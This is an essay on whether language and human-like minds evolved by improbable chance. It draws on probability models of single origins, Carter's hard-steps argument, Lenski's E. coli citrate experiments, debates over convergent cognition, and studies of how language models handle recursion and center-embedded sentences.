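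The same reasoning applies to culture. Hominins were making stone tools long before 600,000 years ago, so if their techniques were already improving from one generation to the next, Neanderthals and modern humans both inherited cumulative culture in the basic sense. Open-ended culture could be more recent. Archaeologists would need signs of it from before Neanderthals had contact with modern humans to count it as a separate Neanderthal innovation.

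Genetic evidence would be the most useful for working out whether language originated once or twice. If Neanderthals and modern humans, after they separated, each acquired different DNA changes that improved the same language abilities, that would favour two origins, whereas one origin would be favoured if nearly all the important changes came before the split. But geneticists cannot yet tell from a genome whether the individual it came from could talk.

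## How much can a single occurrence tell us about the odds?

Even if genetic evidence eventually shows that language originated exactly once, that would put only a loose limit on how likely it was to evolve. Wong argued that a single origin is some evidence of contingency but could not say how much. With a simple model, we can roughly estimate how strong that evidence is and identify when a single origin is no evidence at all.

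### What a count of one rules out

Let *m* be the expected number of independent origins of a trait over a fixed period. If *m* is 3 and the period could somehow run many times, the trait would originate three times per run on average. Suppose that origins happen at random, at a steady rate, and without affecting one another. The chance of no origin is then *e*^(−*m*), and the chance of exactly one is *m* × *e*^(−*m*). For a trait that we already know exists, the useful figure is the chance of exactly one origin given that there was at least one:

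chance of exactly one = *m* / (*e*^*m* − 1).

| Expected number of origins (*m*) | Chance of exactly one, given at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99995 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.03 |

A single origin is evidence against high values of *m*. It is about 29 times as likely if *m* is 0.01 as if *m* is 5. But it is less than twice as likely if *m* is 0.01 as if *m* is 1, and it is almost equally likely at 0.01 and 0.0001, although a trait with the lower value is a hundred times rarer.

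Suppose someone knows that a trait exists and considers 0.0001, 0.01, 1 and 5 equally likely values of *m*. If they then learn that the trait originated only once, they should change the probabilities from 25 percent each to about 38, 38, 22 and 1 percent. They can nearly rule out the highest value, but they still cannot tell which of the two lowest is right.

All this assumes that one origin does not affect the next. If the first origin blocks later ones, as in a priority effect, the chance of exactly one is 1 for every value of *m*, so the count gives no evidence about *m*. Even a small chance of blocking weakens the evidence. If that chance is one in ten, a single origin is only about 8 times as likely at *m* = 0.01 as at *m* = 5, instead of 29 times.

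Lost evidence makes it harder to infer the odds from a single known occurrence, because researchers can count only the origins they recognise. If four out of five origins leave no recognisable trace, a trait that evolves five times on average will look like one that evolves once on average.

### The first language users always find no earlier case

An astronomer who picks a planet at random and examines its whole history could find that language never originated there. The probability of finding exactly one origin is therefore *m* × *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number of origins per planet. This probability is 0.37 if *m* is 1 and 0.0099 if *m* is 0.01, so finding exactly one origin would favour the higher value by about 37 to one.

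People on Earth are in a different position because if language had never evolved here, nobody would be here to discuss it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that occurs when evidence about an outcome is available only to observers whose existence required that outcome. If we correct for it by taking at least one origin as given, we no longer have evidence for the higher value.

Some philosophers reject this correction because they think a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. On that view, the astronomer's figures apply to us too. The rest of this section uses the correction, which is more cautious because it does not treat our existence as evidence that language evolves easily.

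The selection effect also limits what we can learn from the past. The first users of language will find no earlier case, however easily language evolves. We can therefore learn about the odds only from the time since language first evolved, when it could have evolved a second time.

Nobody knows how long that is, and the proposals already described range from under 200,000 years to more than 600,000. Over half a million years, for example, the chance of no second origin is *e*^(−0.05), or about 0.95, if language originates somewhere among animals once every ten million years on average. At one origin per million years, the chance is still 0.61. It falls below 5 percent only if language originates more often than about once every 170,000 years.

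So we should expect no second talking species at almost any believable rate of language evolution. A single occurrence is much more informative for an ancient innovation that could have evolved again at any time in the last two billion years, provided that nothing blocked it and later origins would have left evidence.

### What the long wait adds

Language also took a long time to appear, which is separate evidence about the rate. For about 400 million years, there has been enough oxygen for an animal like a human to live. The table shows how likely such a long wait would be if the rate had been constant.

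| Average rate among all animals | Chance of no language in 400 million years | Chance of no second origin in the next half million |
|---|---|---|
| One per 10 million years | Practically zero | 95% |
| One per 100 million years | 2% | 99.5% |
| One per billion years | 67% | 99.95% |
| One per 10 billion years | 96% | 99.995% |

The wait almost rules out a steady rate of one origin per 10 million years and makes one per 100 million years unlikely, but it hardly helps us choose between one per billion years and one per 10 billion.

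The rate may also have changed. Suppose that no animal could have evolved language until 10 million years ago, when a few lineages had acquired the necessary brains and social lives, and that the rate since then has been one origin per 10 million years. The chance of waiting at least 9.5 million years for the first origin would be 39 percent, so the date of language would be unremarkable.

A low steady rate and a high recent one can therefore both produce a single, late origin, but they give very different odds of another. At one origin per 10 billion years, Earth would probably become uninhabitable before language evolved again. At the high recent rate, the next origin would take about 10 million years on average, if the lineages capable of it survived.

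If language combined older abilities, the rate probably rose, but nobody knows by how much, and it may still be low.

### Carter's argument from the life of the Sun

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human origins to argue that observers like us are rare in the universe. As *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains, he compared three lengths of time. Humans appeared roughly 5 billion years after the Earth formed. The Sun's main, stable phase lasts about 10 billion years. The third length, the average time that intelligent observers take to evolve, is unknown. Carter assumed that this time has nothing to do with how long stars last, and considered three possibilities:

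- If observers usually evolve much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
- If they usually take about as long as they took here, two unrelated processes happen to have similar timescales, which would be a coincidence.
- If they usually take far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce any. The few that do must produce them before their star fails, so an arrival partway through the Sun's life is no surprise.

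Carter chose the third. He suggested that evolution had to pass through "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the time available. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* rises roughly in proportion to *t*^*n*. On the rare planets that succeed, observers therefore appear, on average, a fraction *n* / (*n* + 1) of the way through the available time, which is halfway for one step and four-fifths of the way for four.

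Because the Sun was about halfway through its stable phase, Carter settled on one or two hard steps. Later models suggested that the biosphere, or at least its land plants, would die out 1 to 1.9 billion years from now. By those estimates, 70 to 80 percent of the available time has passed, which fits more hard steps. But a single arrival time is weak evidence about the number of steps. Even with only one hard step, a fifth of the planets that produce observers would do so in the last fifth of the available time.

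The timing also doesn't show how hard the steps are. If each step usually takes far longer than the time available, successful planets will finish at about the same point whether one planet in a thousand succeeds or one in a trillion.

The timing also doesn't show which steps were hard. Carter's candidates were the origin of the genetic code and a final advance in brain development. Mills and colleagues compared eight publications that list possible hard steps, and all eight include the origin of life and the origin of *Homo sapiens* or its intelligence. One of John Barrow and Frank Tipler's tests for a hard step was whether it happened only once. This test is weak because a trait expected to evolve once on average will, if it evolves at all, pass more often than not.

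The main reply to Carter is that evolution had to wait for slow changes in the Earth. Mills and colleagues argue this from the rise of oxygen. If they are right, observers could appear late even if they evolved quickly once conditions allowed, which makes Carter's first possibility plausible again. Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it. The rise of oxygen also cannot explain the 400 million years in the table above, because that period began only once there was enough oxygen.

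### A one-off innovation that researchers could rerun

Researchers can't rerun the evolution of language, but they have done so for citrate use, which evolved only once in Richard Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli*. They still disagree about whether the innovation was rare.

The bacteria live in flasks of broth with a little glucose, which is their usual food, and much more citrate. Every day someone moves 1 percent of each population into fresh broth. *E. coli* can use citrate without oxygen because it has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell. The gene is normally off when oxygen is present. In the successful population, a mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed one copy of *citT* next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.

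Zachary Blount, who ran the replays, describes two possible explanations in American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017). The population might have gotten, by luck, a rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the twelve at any time. In that case, populations restarted from early ancestors should evolve citrate use as often as those restarted from late ones. Or earlier mutations might have made the trait more likely, in which case populations restarted from late ancestors should evolve it more often.

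The replays took Blount nearly three years and involved dozens of frozen samples and more than 40 trillion cells. Citrate use evolved again 17 times, always from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Blount, Borland and Lenski reported the results in 2008 and concluded that the trait had depended on the population's history.

Later work suggested that this history involved acetate, the acid in vinegar. The bacteria leaked acetate while feeding on glucose, and some of their descendants evolved to feed on it. Cells process acetate and citrate through the same chemical cycle, so adapting to acetate happened to prepare them for citrate. Erik Quandt found that citrate use became harmful without the third of three acetate mutations. Some of the other populations had one or both of the first two mutations, but none had all three.

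### Forty-six more origins

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016), Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich tested whether the conditions of Lenski's experiment had delayed the evolution of citrate use. They gave *E. coli* citrate either as its only food or with a little glucose or glycerol. They kept some cultures in the same flask throughout and moved others to fresh broth weekly instead of daily. These conditions gave cells that could use citrate a large and lasting advantage.

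Van Hofwegen and colleagues obtained 46 independent mutants that used citrate, some within 12 generations. The genomes they sequenced had the same kinds of mutation as Lenski's population. The team concluded that the trait's rarity was "an artifact of the experimental conditions". They also thought the trait was not much of an innovation, because the bacteria had only changed when and how strongly they used existing genes.

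Counting in generations exaggerates the contrast. Lenski's bacteria go through 12 generations in about two days, while bacteria transferred once a week take about two weeks because they spend most of that time without glucose and hardly divide. The mutants the team lists took 19 to 134 days to appear, which is still very fast compared with 15 years. Lenski's original strain also evolved citrate use in these experiments, after 63 days, but only in a weak form.

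*Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments* (Roth and Maisnier-Patin, 2016) explains why daily transfers could cause such a long delay. A cell with extra copies of *citT* may grow slightly on citrate once the glucose has run out. But the extra copies probably slow growth on glucose, and about one in 100 of these cells loses them in each generation. Each transfer discards 99 percent of the population and begins another round of growth on glucose, so the extra copies tend to disappear before a better mutation can build on them. On this account, the population needed longer periods of selection, not an earlier mutation to prepare it.

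### Does the count of one in twelve decide it?

The critics also argue that luck alone could explain the original result. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit^+^ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) estimates that a cell has about a 1 in 100 trillion chance of acquiring the two mutations needed for strong citrate use. Lenski's experiment had produced roughly 100 trillion cells by the time the trait appeared, so the expected number of origins would be about one. By the formula above, if the trait evolved at least once, the chance that it evolved exactly once would be 58 percent.

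So the count is what we might expect from luck, but it also fits Blount's explanation. The replays are better evidence because they compare early and late ancestors, and the critics' estimate does not explain why only the late ones succeeded. The estimate also treats the two mutations as a single event, although weak citrate users had appeared by generation 31,500 and strong ones by 33,000, so the second mutation could occur among the descendants of a cell that already had the first.

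Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that neither explanation was complete. They inserted an active copy of *citT* into strains from different points in the population's history and measured how well each competed with an otherwise identical strain. The gene gave the ancestor an advantage of about 1 percent, close to the smallest difference they could detect. In the lineage that eventually evolved citrate use, the advantage was just over 2 percent. But the gene harmed 11 of 23 other strains from the population's history, reducing competitive fitness by more than 20 percent in five of them.

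Leon and colleagues conclude that the first step towards citrate use was available from the start, but that mutations improving growth on glucose gave a much larger advantage. A weak citrate user would have lost to competitors with those mutations before it could improve. Some lineages then changed in ways that made the step harmful. Citrate use could succeed only in a lineage where the step was beneficial again, and only after other improvements had slowed.

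This explains the long delay and the advantage of late ancestors in the replays. It also shows that a useful trait can take a long time to evolve even when the first step is easy and slightly beneficial. Something similar could have happened with language if the first small improvements in communication helped less than changes such as stronger jaws or better camouflage, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

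### What each side means by "rare"

Blount calls *E. coli* mutants that can use citrate in the presence of oxygen "vanishingly rare", noting that researchers reported only one in the twentieth century. He accepts that the trait can evolve faster, but says this usually takes long periods of intense selection that *E. coli* doesn't normally experience in the laboratory or in nature, so by "rare" he means rare under ordinary conditions.

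Minnich and Hovde ask how readily citrate use evolves when selection strongly favours it. They also note that Lenski's strain has a defect in *dcuS*, a gene that helps cells recover a substance they lose when they take in citrate. They think all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if Lenski had started with K-12, a common laboratory strain without the defect.

The two claims are compatible because citrate use is rare in Lenski's strain with daily transfers and common in K-12 when the bacteria have weeks to exploit citrate. Minnich and Hovde take their results as evidence against contingency, but a defect inherited from an ancestor is part of a strain's history. If the defect is why only one population in twelve evolved citrate use instead of all twelve, the outcome still depended on the past, though on a different part of it than Blount identified.

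Researchers could change both the selection and the ancestor with the bacteria, but for language they have only one planet and one history. They cannot tell from a single case whether language would still be rare if selection for communication were stronger, or if evolution started from a different ancestor.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues suggest an experiment that could settle more of the dispute, in which frozen samples from all twelve populations are revived and given longer periods with citrate as the only food left. If early and late samples did equally well, the daily transfers would be the better explanation for the delay. If late samples from the successful population still did better than the rest, its history would matter even under strong selection.

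## Do one-off innovations show that human-like minds are contingent?

The argument from a single origin has three premises: language originated only once, it did so because its origin was improbable, and it is central to human-like minds. If all three are true, human-like minds are contingent. The first is true as far as anyone knows, but a single origin is very weak evidence for the second. People with firm views on how probable the origin of language was therefore rely mostly on what has evolved in other lineages, and they disagree about what that evidence shows.

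The philosopher Rachell Powell expects that evolution would produce complex minds again, but not cumulative culture. Geerat Vermeij, the palaeontologist who compared one-off and repeated innovations, expects that even language would reappear. Conway Morris (2010) goes further in *Evolution*, calling evolution in general "remarkably predictable".

### Minds that evolved more than once

Russell Powell's book *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) begins by defending part of Gould's view. Early steps in an embryo's development control later ones, so once a lineage has evolved many steps that depend on an early one, a mutation that alters the early step usually wrecks the whole animal. Accidents that shaped the first animal bodies more than half a billion years ago would therefore have become permanent. According to a 2020 review for the bookseller NHBS, Powell distinguishes "deep" replays of life's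 tape, which start before those body plans became fixed, from "shallow" ones, which start afterwards. Most examples of convergence are shallow. Sabre teeth evolved separately in two groups of mammals, but both groups already had a mammal's jaw. A trait counts against Gould's view only if it recurs in animals with fundamentally different bodies.

Powell thinks that complex cognition evolved more than once. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, she says that brains evolved separately in arthropods (the group that includes insects), vertebrates and cephalopods, each time in active animals that found their way by sight. She is most impressed by bees, which can learn to choose by whether two shapes are the same or different and then apply the rule to smells. She also thinks that bees, like people, perceive a single scene of objects that each have a place and several properties.

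Cases where intelligence evolved outside the human lineage avoid the observation selection effect, because people could easily have found themselves on a planet where it evolved only in their own ancestors. These cases are therefore evidence that intelligence evolves readily, although the lineages involved, like those that evolved eyes, share a common ancestor and so are not fully independent.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that these animals have converged on the same thing. They argue that psychologists take abilities they know from people, such as planning and reasoning, look for them in other species, and call the result convergence. Researchers have called crows "feathered apes", for example. Barton and Barrett also doubt that anyone can separate thinking from sensing and moving. The first visual area of a macaque's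 cortex is 51 percent of the size of a human's, while the later visual areas are only 14 percent. Those later areas also contribute to attention and working memory, so it is unclear where vision stops and thought begins. If thinking depends so much on an animal's senses and body, the "intelligence" of a bee and that of a crow might have little in common.

Powell would reply that biologists should define a trait by its function. If they defined an eye by how the human eye works, they would have to conclude that octopuses can't see. This is a good reply for vision, because researchers can test whether an animal responds to an image. But they have no agreed test for reasoning, as the dispute over crows and water tubes showed. The case for repeated evolution is therefore strong for learning guided by sight and weaker for planning and reasoning, but it doesn't extend to language.

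### Why cumulative culture could be a fluke

Powell told Carroll that cumulative culture is the "focal point of contingency." She could list 30 or 40 adaptations that helped make it possible, and many of them evolved for unrelated reasons. Human ancestors needed free hands to make fine tools, for example, but they probably started walking upright because it took less energy than knuckle-walking. Millions of years passed before they made much use of their hands' precision.

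Her other reason is that people, in her account, had language, imitation and close cooperation for hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps more than a million, before their culture began to accumulate. For 99 percent of human history, she says, they had no more effect on their surroundings than other social carnivores did. She also cites an estimate that only about 2,000 people were left after the Toba volcano erupted some 70,000 to 75,000 years ago. Other researchers dispute that figure, but the human population was small and could certainly have died out before its culture began to accumulate.

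The 99 percent figure depends on when human history begins and what counts as cumulative culture. If history begins a million years ago and culture took off with farming, about 10,000 years ago, the figure is right. If it begins with the first anatomically modern humans, about 200,000 years ago, the figure is 95 percent. Stone tools were improving long before farming, so Powell's late date fits open-ended culture better than cumulative culture in the basic sense.

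The delay is also weaker evidence of chance than it first appears. People in the Middle East, China, Mexico and several other places took up farming independently, within a few thousand years of one another. If the last step had been a fluke, it should have happened in one place and spread from there. Several origins after such a long delay suggest that something, perhaps the ice age climate, had held all these populations back. Farming would have been fairly likely once that obstacle was gone, and any improbable step would have come earlier.

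The ability to learn complicated skills from others may be a one-off innovation. In 1996 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed that this ability would have difficulty evolving in the first place. An animal that can copy complicated skills benefits only if others nearby have them. Such skills don't build up where no animal can copy them, so the first animal with the ability would need a larger brain or a longer childhood but gain nothing in return.

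Suppose that the ability costs an animal *c* percent of its offspring, that a complicated skill is worth *B* percent, and that *a* is the chance of finding someone to learn one from. Then

net advantage = *a* × *B* − *c*.

If *B* is 10 and *c* is 3, the ability pays only when *a* is above 0.3.

| Chance of finding a skill worth copying (*a*) | Net advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3% |
| 0.1 | −2% |
| 0.3 | 0 |
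| 0.6 | +3% |

Natural selection would remove the ability from any population that starts near the top of the table, but would favour it in one that had already reached the bottom. A lineage could reach the bottom if the ability first evolved for another purpose, such as keeping track of companions, or if a change in its surroundings made even simple borrowed skills very valuable. Both routes depend on events unrelated to how useful culture eventually becomes.

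This is the most convincing reason for premise 2 because it explains how an extremely useful trait could still be rare. But it applies only if the ability was in fact a burden and had no other use. The chimpanzees with the vending machine and the bumblebees with the two-step box already had some ability to learn skills that nobody in their group had invented. If animals commonly have that much ability, the early stages may have been little burden to human ancestors, and the obstacle would have to come later.

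### The charge of ignoring contrary evidence

In a 2021 review of Powell's book, Letitia Meynell objects that Powell overlooks contrary evidence and other plausible approaches at several key points. At best, in her view, he describes how human-like cognition could have become common in the universe, without showing that it did. Meynell also thinks the book is still human-centered, because Powell makes human-like cognition the outcome to look for elsewhere but reserves the most important part of it for humans.

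Powell (2025) lists no direct reply on her CV. But Powell and Mikhalevich (2023), in *Wonderful Mind*, address the broader complaint. They argue that convergence and Gould's contingency, which most people treat as rivals, both count against the idea that evolution progresses towards humans. Powell gave Carroll the example of Gould's reasoning that without the asteroid that ended the age of dinosaurs, there would have been no intelligent mammals, and so no intelligence. She said this overlooks the dinosaurs, which were probably clever themselves, as many birds, their living descendants, are.

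This fairly answers the charge of putting humans first, at least for the half of the theory about minds in general, but it doesn't answer the charge about evidence. Barton and Barrett's paper shows that there is at least one serious alternative to treating intelligence as a single trait that many animals acquired, and anyone who calls minds "law-like" has to argue against that alternative. The claim about cumulative culture is less open to this objection, since it doesn't require finding the same kind of mind in a bee and a person.

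### Would language come back?

Vermeij believes that if life evolved again, it would follow a similar course with different species and timing. According to UC Davis, he considers photosynthesis, seeds, mineralised bones and human language such good ideas that he expects them to reappear at other times and in somewhat different forms. One of his examples is the barnacle, which is related to crabs and lobsters but lives much like a clam as an adult. In Live Science's *Evolution Predictable Everywhere in the Universe, Scientist Says*, he says that some traits recur because they are advantageous in many circumstances, and others because they arise easily.

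He therefore rejects premise 2, and he doubts premise 1 because of gaps in the fossil record. But his two reasons are separate, and nobody has shown that language arises easily. Its usefulness doesn't show this, because a trait can be very valuable once established and still be hard to evolve in the first place, as the example of copying skills shows. Powell also denies that any trait is always an advantage. An animal with plenty of grass to eat, for example, may do better with a small brain that uses little energy.

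Vermeij's later work with Tracy Thomson gives his view a more general basis. They found that new traits appeared much faster early in the history of molluscs than later. Many of those traits then evolved again in other molluscs, sometimes in modified form. According to UC Davis, they concluded that mollusc evolution has become more predictable, even though the number of species has grown, because later events mostly repeat earlier ones.

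We would expect a slowdown like this if molluscs could evolve only a limited number of useful traits, because most of those traits would appear early and later molluscs would mostly repeat them. If the same traits would be available on a second run of evolution, Vermeij is right. But we would also expect a slowdown on Gould's view. If early accidents fixed the basic mollusc body, later molluscs could only vary it, and so they would repeat themselves. A second run might then produce different traits. The mollusc record shows that evolution can become more predictable from its own past, but that past could still have been an accident.

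Language fits the pattern badly because it appeared more than 500 million years into the history of animals, when most innovations should have been repeats. Vermeij applies the same principle to human inventions and social structures, so he could say that language came at the beginning of a new history, the history of culture. But without a rule for when a new history begins, anyone could explain any one-off innovation that way.

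| Who | Trait in question | What they dispute | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernst Mayr | High intelligence | Nothing in the argument | Very few of the thousands of animal groups have it |
| Powell | Cumulative culture | That minds in general depend on it (premise 3) | Complex minds evolved repeatedly without it |
| Vermeij | Language | That it was improbable (premise 2), and perhaps that it arose once (premise 1) | Useful traits recur, and fossils are missing |
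| Carl Sagan | Whatever lets a creature build a radio telescope | That language is the only way to get there (premise 3) | There may be many routes |

### Whether, when, in what form and with what else

Vermeij says that language would evolve again, but at another time and in another form, so he concedes a good deal of contingency. The question of whether language would evolve again combines several others: whether any lineage would evolve it, when, in what form, and which other traits its speakers would have. The evidence is much better on some of these than on others.

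The form of a communication system depends heavily on where a lineage starts. In *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, a 2026 review, the biologist Terry Ord describes Caribbean lizards called anoles, whose males defend their territories with head-bobs, push-ups and a coloured throat fan. Rivals can easily miss these displays in dim forest with leaves blowing about. Jamaican anoles flick the fan out very fast, because an ancestor evolved the muscle for it. Puerto Rican anoles, which descend from a branch that never evolved this muscle, wait for calmer moments to display and change the speed and length of their head-bobs to suit the conditions. When researchers used robot lizards to display to wild anoles, the two methods worked equally well at a distance.

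Chance can change the form communication takes even when the starting point is the same. Ord recounts a simulation in which populations of robots searched for food in identical arenas. Each robot had coloured lights, a simple neural network and an artificial genome. The robots soon evolved ways to signal where the food was, but some populations used one colour and others two, depending on the order in which new behaviours had arisen. If language evolved again, it could therefore differ greatly from any human language. Sign languages already show that it need not use sound. The robots are poor evidence on whether language would evolve at all, since the experimenters had supplied the lights and a reason to cooperate.

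Powell calls the mistake of assuming that traits come as a package the "bundling fallacy". Science fiction used to put human intelligence in bodies with two arms and two legs. The film *Arrival* puts it in something like an octopus, which is more imaginative but still adds a human-like mind to a whole animal from Earth. Real animals have many of the same traits in other combinations, as songbirds and apes do with the parts of language. Some ants grow fungi and keep other animals as livestock without having language. Workers in many insect societies, also without language, stop one another from breeding, which Powell counts as enforcing social rules. Because these examples come from many separate lineages, they are good evidence that another species with language could lack much of what people associate with it.

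Timing is harder to judge because language evolved only once, which leaves us a single date. Mammals might have stayed small and marginal for much longer if an asteroid had not killed most of the dinosaurs. In the experiments with *E. coli*, citrate use took 15 years to appear under one feeding schedule and only weeks or months under others. Even a trait that is nearly certain to evolve can therefore arrive at very different times. Gould, Powell and Vermeij would probably all agree with this.

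The argument from a single origin is about whether any lineage would evolve language, and the evidence is poorest on that question. Ord's review adds a little to the case for contingency. Nearly two-thirds of reported convergences are between species in the same family, and there are surprisingly few solid examples in animal signals, though Ord can't tell whether they are rare or researchers haven't looked enough. Distant relatives under the same pressure more often evolve different solutions. If that holds for language, a lineage far from the apes would be likelier to solve the problems of group life in some other way, as ants have, than to evolve language. But this concerns the odds for a single lineage, and with enough lineages and enough time, one might still evolve it.

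### Is anything central missing from an ape or a crow?

Premise 3 is that the one-off trait is central to human-like minds. The best candidates are recursion and open-ended culture, but great apes and crows appear to lack open-ended culture and perhaps recursion too. If their minds still have everything that matters in a human-like mind, the argument fails even if both traits were flukes.

Animals without language have many mental abilities. Barton and Barrett mention that New Caledonian crows select tools they will need later. Great apes can anticipate where a person will look for an object when that person is wrong about where it is, which seems to require tracking what someone else believes. Researchers still argue over how the animals do these things, and simpler explanations may be enough for some of them. But an animal that remembers, prepares for the future and anticipates the mistakes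 of others has a good part of what people ordinarily mean by a mind.

Powell goes further and says that humans are no smarter than dolphins and just benefited from cumulative culture. She also believes that people were full persons before that culture took off. If she is right, open-ended culture cannot be central to a human mind, because humans had human minds without it for most of their history. Her account therefore suggests that civilisation is contingent but leaves open whether minds like ours are. It doesn't rule out language as central to a human mind, because she thinks those early people already had it.

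However, much of what people can do in their heads came from culture. Children learn to count with number words that somebody had to invent. A person born into a group without such words would have the same brain, but could not multiply or keep accounts, and would probably never ask questions such as whether there is a largest prime number. Someone who thinks such thoughts are essential to a human-like mind will say that an ape lacks something central, however well it remembers and plans.

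Recursion may matter in a similar way. People think not only about what a friend believes, but about what the friend believes a third person wants. Promises, gossip and fiction all rely on such nested thoughts. An animal that could track a mistaken belief but never embed one belief in another would miss much of human social life. However, people rarely need more than a few levels, and they struggle with sentences that have more than two levels of center-embedding. A mind with a fixed limit of three levels would hardly differ from a human one in practice. The central ability would then be embedding a few levels deep, and unlimited recursion would not be essential. That makes premise 3 easier to accept but premise 1 harder to defend, because other animals are more likely to share a limited ability.

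Sagan's standard, whether a creature can build a radio telescope, gives a clearer result. No individual could invent one alone, because it takes skills and knowledge that have accumulated over many generations and kept branching into new areas. Open-ended culture is therefore central by this standard, and apes and crows lack it. Recursion is central too if a species could not pass on that much knowledge without it, but there is no known case that would test this.

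## Do language models count as a second origin of language?

Computer programs called language models, such as ChatGPT, now write fluently and answer questions on almost any subject. They don't count as a second origin of language, because they learned it from text that people wrote, so they don't make premise 1 of the argument false. But they are evidence on the separate question of whether a learner needs a human brain to acquire syntax.

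### How a model gets its language

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers split a body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A training program then checks which token the writer used and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. If the text is "the keys to the cabinet are", training makes "are" a little more likely after "the keys to the cabinet" and makes "is" a little less likely. Nothing in the text labels "keys" as the subject. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) notes that developers typically train large models on trillions of words, and describes a variant in which the model fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

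Copying in this sense means getting language from people who already have it. Language models and four-year-olds both do this, even though they can produce sentences that nobody has produced before. A new model therefore doesn't count as another origin of language, any more than a new child does.

Learnability (whether some kind of learner can pick up an existing language) can be very different from the odds of origin (whether a lineage without language will evolve the capacity for it and then create one). For example, most children who go to school learn to read within a few years, but people have invented writing from scratch only a handful of times.

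Learnability still affects premise 2 indirectly. If a learner needs brain circuits specialized for syntax, those circuits had to evolve first, and their origin may have been the improbable event. If general learning is enough, less had to evolve. But that general learning would have to be unusually powerful, because no ape raised among people has acquired a full human language.

### Can models analyse recursion?

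One way to test a model for recursion is to ask it to explain the structure of a sentence. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes gave models this task in *Large linguistic models* (2023), and a February 2025 version of the paper reports results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o1, and Meta's Llama 3.1. Of these, only o1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. The researchers wrote 30 new sentences. For each one, a model had to identify whether the sentence was recursive, name the kind of recursion, draw the structure as a tree and add another layer of the same kind. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the answers by majority vote.

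All four models nearly always recognised recursion, but the test sentences all seem to have been recursive, so always answering yes would have earned full marks. The trees were harder, and the students accepted 87 percent of those from o1 but only about 36 percent from each of the other three models. One test sentence was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented." When asked to add another layer of recursion, o1 produced "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented." The new sentence is hard to read but grammatical, and it means that a philosopher whom Nietzsche admired wrote the prose.

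In a separate task, o1 correctly diagrammed displacement (as in "guess what boys eat") in 93 percent of sentences, while none of the other models exceeded 27 percent.

Beguš and colleagues point out that sentences with several levels of center-embedding are very rare, so o1 had probably seen few to imitate. But they expect that the training text included linguistics papers and teaching materials. The model may therefore have learned to analyse recursion as students do, from people who had already worked out how. To rule out memorised answers, the team invented 30 small languages, each with its own sound rule. o1 correctly identified where the rule applied in 19 of them.

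The headline of Quanta Magazine's *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human* (2025) compares the models to a human expert, but the experiment had no human test-takers. Drawing syntax trees is also not a good measure of whether someone has syntax, since most fluent speakers couldn't do it.

Models do worse when they have to work out a grammar they can't recall. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (November 2026) reports that when the test prevented models from recognising a language, they defaulted to whatever feature is most common among the world's languages.

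### Center-embedded sentences

Understanding a nested sentence is closer to what speakers do than drawing its syntax tree. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and 31 models the same questions. One question was whom the student liked in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". The answer is the teacher. In results from October 2025, people answered 32 percent of such questions correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 each answered 98 percent correctly. Some small models did worse than people.

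The conditions favoured the models. People saw the words one at a time, for less than half a second each, and couldn't look back. They then had five seconds to answer, whereas a model has the whole sentence available throughout. The gap reflects memory as well as grammar, so people would presumably have done better with the sentence in front of them.

GPT-5 did much worse on "garden-path" sentences, which lead readers to an interpretation they then have to abandon. For example, "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" doesn't mean that the man hunted the deer. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 got 47 percent of these sentences right, while people got 26 percent. With more reasoning, its average over all seven types of difficult sentence rose from about 66 to 89 percent.

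A model could also answer some questions correctly without using syntax, because dogs chase cats more often than cats chase dogs. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) therefore paired plausible sentences with implausible ones of the same structure, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". It used up to six levels of embedding and tested three models, each with and without written reasoning. The table gives the October 2025 results for one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on simple questions about who did what.

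| Levels of embedding | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 84% | 67% | 98% | 93% |
| 6 | 81% | 43% | 95% | 92% |

The model relied more on plausibility as the sentences became more deeply nested when it answered without reasoning. Reasoning let it follow six levels of nesting even when the meaning was no help. It still got only about 60 percent of the hardest questions right at that depth, but those questions are a poor test of syntax. One example is a question about what events led to a dog's barking, when the sentence states only that a mailman startled the dog and that it barked.

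The study's human comparison was a pilot with 24 volunteers, three for each sentence. On plausible sentences with one to four levels, they scored 83, 67, 39 and 72 percent. Four levels are unlikely to be easier than three, so the sample was probably too small to serve as a baseline.

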